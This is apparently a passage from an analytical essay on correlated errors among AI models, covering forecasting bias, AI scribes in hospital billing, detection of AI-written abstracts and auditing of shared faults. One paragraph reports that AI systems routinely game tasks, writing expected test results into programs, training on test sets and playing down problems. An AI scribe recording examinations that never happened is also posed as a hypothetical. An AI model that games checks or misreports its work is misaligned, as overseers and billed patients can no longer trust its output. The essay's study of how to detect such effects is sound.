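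The correlation of 0.77 also needs a baseline, which is well above zero because the same outcome enters both errors. Suppose 40 per cent of events happen, and two forecasters each give those events a probability 40 points higher on average than the rest. If their forecasts otherwise vary independently, with a standard deviation of 25 points, their errors will have a correlation of about 0.58. Spiro contrasts 0.77 with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 among people, but the human values come from earlier research, not from the same 568 questions. The three models probably share more than skill alone would produce, but less than the raw correlation suggests.

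All three models overestimated how often events would happen, GPT-4o by 12 points on average, Claude by 7 and Gemini by 14. To someone who saw only the forecasts, GPT-4o and Gemini would have looked close together and Claude somewhat low. Yet Claude was the most accurate of the three, as Barclays, also an apparent outlier, probably was among the LIBOR banks. Finding that all three models' forecasts were too high required comparing them with the outcomes.

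Spiro also tested whether human forecasters on Metaculus had moved towards the models after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. On 179 questions that were open before and after the launch, their combined forecasts moved in the models' direction, but no more than would be expected from their movement towards the true outcomes. The study had only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as its own estimate, so it is weak evidence on whether people copy the models' errors. Metaculus users were far more accurate than any of the three models, which makes them unlikely to copy the models uncritically.

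People may instead have passed their biases to the models. Before ChatGPT, people overestimated most on largely the same topics as the models, with a correlation of 0.87. The correlation is based on only five topics and could be a coincidence. But if people did pass on their biases, human judgements from before the AI era would be a poor outside comparison for some errors, because they would contain the same errors.

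### Why correlated errors are not correlated gaming

Suppose two hospitals code the same 1,000 visits, and the software at each gets 100 of them wrong. If both make identical errors on the same 100 visits, half too high and half too low by equal amounts, neither hospital's average bill changes. If each instead codes a different 100 visits too high, all by the same amount, both average bills rise equally even though none of the errors coincide. An insurer that compares averages would miss this second problem, and a study of correlated errors would not flag it either.

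Uniform gaming depends on whether a model shifts its users' results in one direction, and on how much that shift varies between users. Coinciding errors are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for it. In the arithmetic of common gaming, a shift that every user receives is part of the common amount *G*, and whatever an organisation's own prompts, staff and incentives add or remove is part of its departure, *d*ᵢ.

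Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* says that current AI systems routinely take unintended actions to score well on tasks, such as writing the expected test results into a program, training on the test set and playing down problems. It does not compare different companies' models. OpenAI's audit of a programming benchmark found memorised tasks in three companies' models, but not how much each had gained. A proper comparison would give several companies' models the same tasks, instructions and opportunities to cheat, and count how often each model cheated. Cheating at the same rate could still change the models' scores by different amounts.

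None of the studies of correlated errors described here measures whether different organisations that use the same model game their results in similar ways. Measuring that would require data from several organisations using each of at least two models, and a second measure unaffected by the gaming. Researchers could then test whether organisations with the same model had inflated their results by more similar amounts than organisations with different models. They would also have to allow for incentives, since hospitals that choose the same scribe may do so because they want the same increase in revenue. Hospital billing data don't yet permit this test, because researchers studying rising bills rarely know which model produced a note. Organisations can also produce uniform results without sharing a model, as Moody's and S&P did when they reached the same grades from different assumptions.

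### Traces that a shared model leaves

Sharing a model could also make its effects easier to find. Thousands of texts from one model are likely to repeat the same words and phrases, whereas people who write without AI have different habits. Kobak and colleagues used this to estimate how many biomedical abstracts researchers had written with AI, by looking for words that had become more common than expected from their use in earlier years.

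Suppose past trends predict that a word will appear in 1 per cent of this year's abstracts, but it appears in 6 per cent. If AI is the only new influence on the word, it affected at least 5 per cent of abstracts. The true share is probably higher, because many AI-assisted abstracts won't contain that word. If AI adds the word to half of the abstracts it is used on, the share is 10 per cent.

This method compares abstracts with those from an earlier period, outside the peer group, so it gets stronger as AI use spreads. If every researcher used the same model, the year's abstracts would differ from earlier ones even though none stood out among its peers. The method estimates the share of abstracts written with AI but can't identify individual papers, since some people used the word without AI. It also detects AI use rather than gaming, because AI may make an abstract clearer without changing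 the findings it reports.

Shared wrong answers can also suggest that models have a common origin. On Helm, Kim and colleagues found that a Google model, text-unicorn, and a model from the company Writer, palmyra-x-v3, were both wrong on about 22 per cent of the questions. They gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of those, differing on only about four of some 3,100. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated direct relationship between the two. The match resembles the blocks of identical answers that Jacob and Levitt searched for in Chicago. It gives an auditor good reason to ask whether the two models have a common origin, though it doesn't prove that they do.

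Traces of this kind could fill the gap in Wennberg and colleagues' data about which hospitals used AI scribes. Phrases typical of a particular scribe might have shown which notes it drafted and when each hospital began using it. With those dates, an investigator could compare hospitals before and after adoption, even if all of them had adopted a scribe by the time the investigation began. The phrases become less useful if vendors change their templates or doctors start to imitate the software's wording.

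### From one confirmed fault to all its users

An auditor who confirms a fault in a shared model can use it to decide where to look next. Suppose 5 per cent of hospitals record examinations that never took place, each for its own reasons. Finding one such hospital leaves the chance that the next has the same fault at about 5 per cent. But if the auditor judges it 80 per cent likely that the fault comes from an AI scribe that 40 hospitals use, the chance at each of the other 39 is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 81 per cent. The auditor should check those hospitals first.

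Carmakers use the same reasoning when they recall a model without waiting for every car to fail, which works because the cars have the same part. But two hospitals with the same scribe may have different note templates, instructions and software versions, and doctors at one may correct drafts that doctors at the other sign unread. If the fault appears only with a setting that half the hospitals use, the chance that each of the other hospitals has overbilled falls to about 43 per cent. That is still far above 5 per cent, but too low to assume that any particular hospital has overbilled.

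Local settings also limit what an auditor can conclude about amounts. If a fault raises one hospital's bills by 4 per cent, an insurer can't fairly deduct 4 per cent from every other user's bills unless the settings that affect the fault are the same. A clean result at one hospital doesn't clear the rest either, since that hospital may have switched off the feature that causes the fault.

The auditor can find out which part of the system is responsible by testing the scribe directly. Actors could perform a medical visit in which, for example, the doctor never listens to the patient's chest. The auditor would play a recording of the visit to the scribe, using several hospitals' settings. If every draft reports a normal chest examination, the fault probably lies in the model or in the vendor's standard instructions. If only some do, comparing the hospitals' settings should narrow down the cause.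 Because the auditor knows what happened in the visit, the test works even if every hospital uses the same scribe. But the test has to use the versions of the scribe that the hospitals were running when they sent the bills, and vendors may not have kept them.
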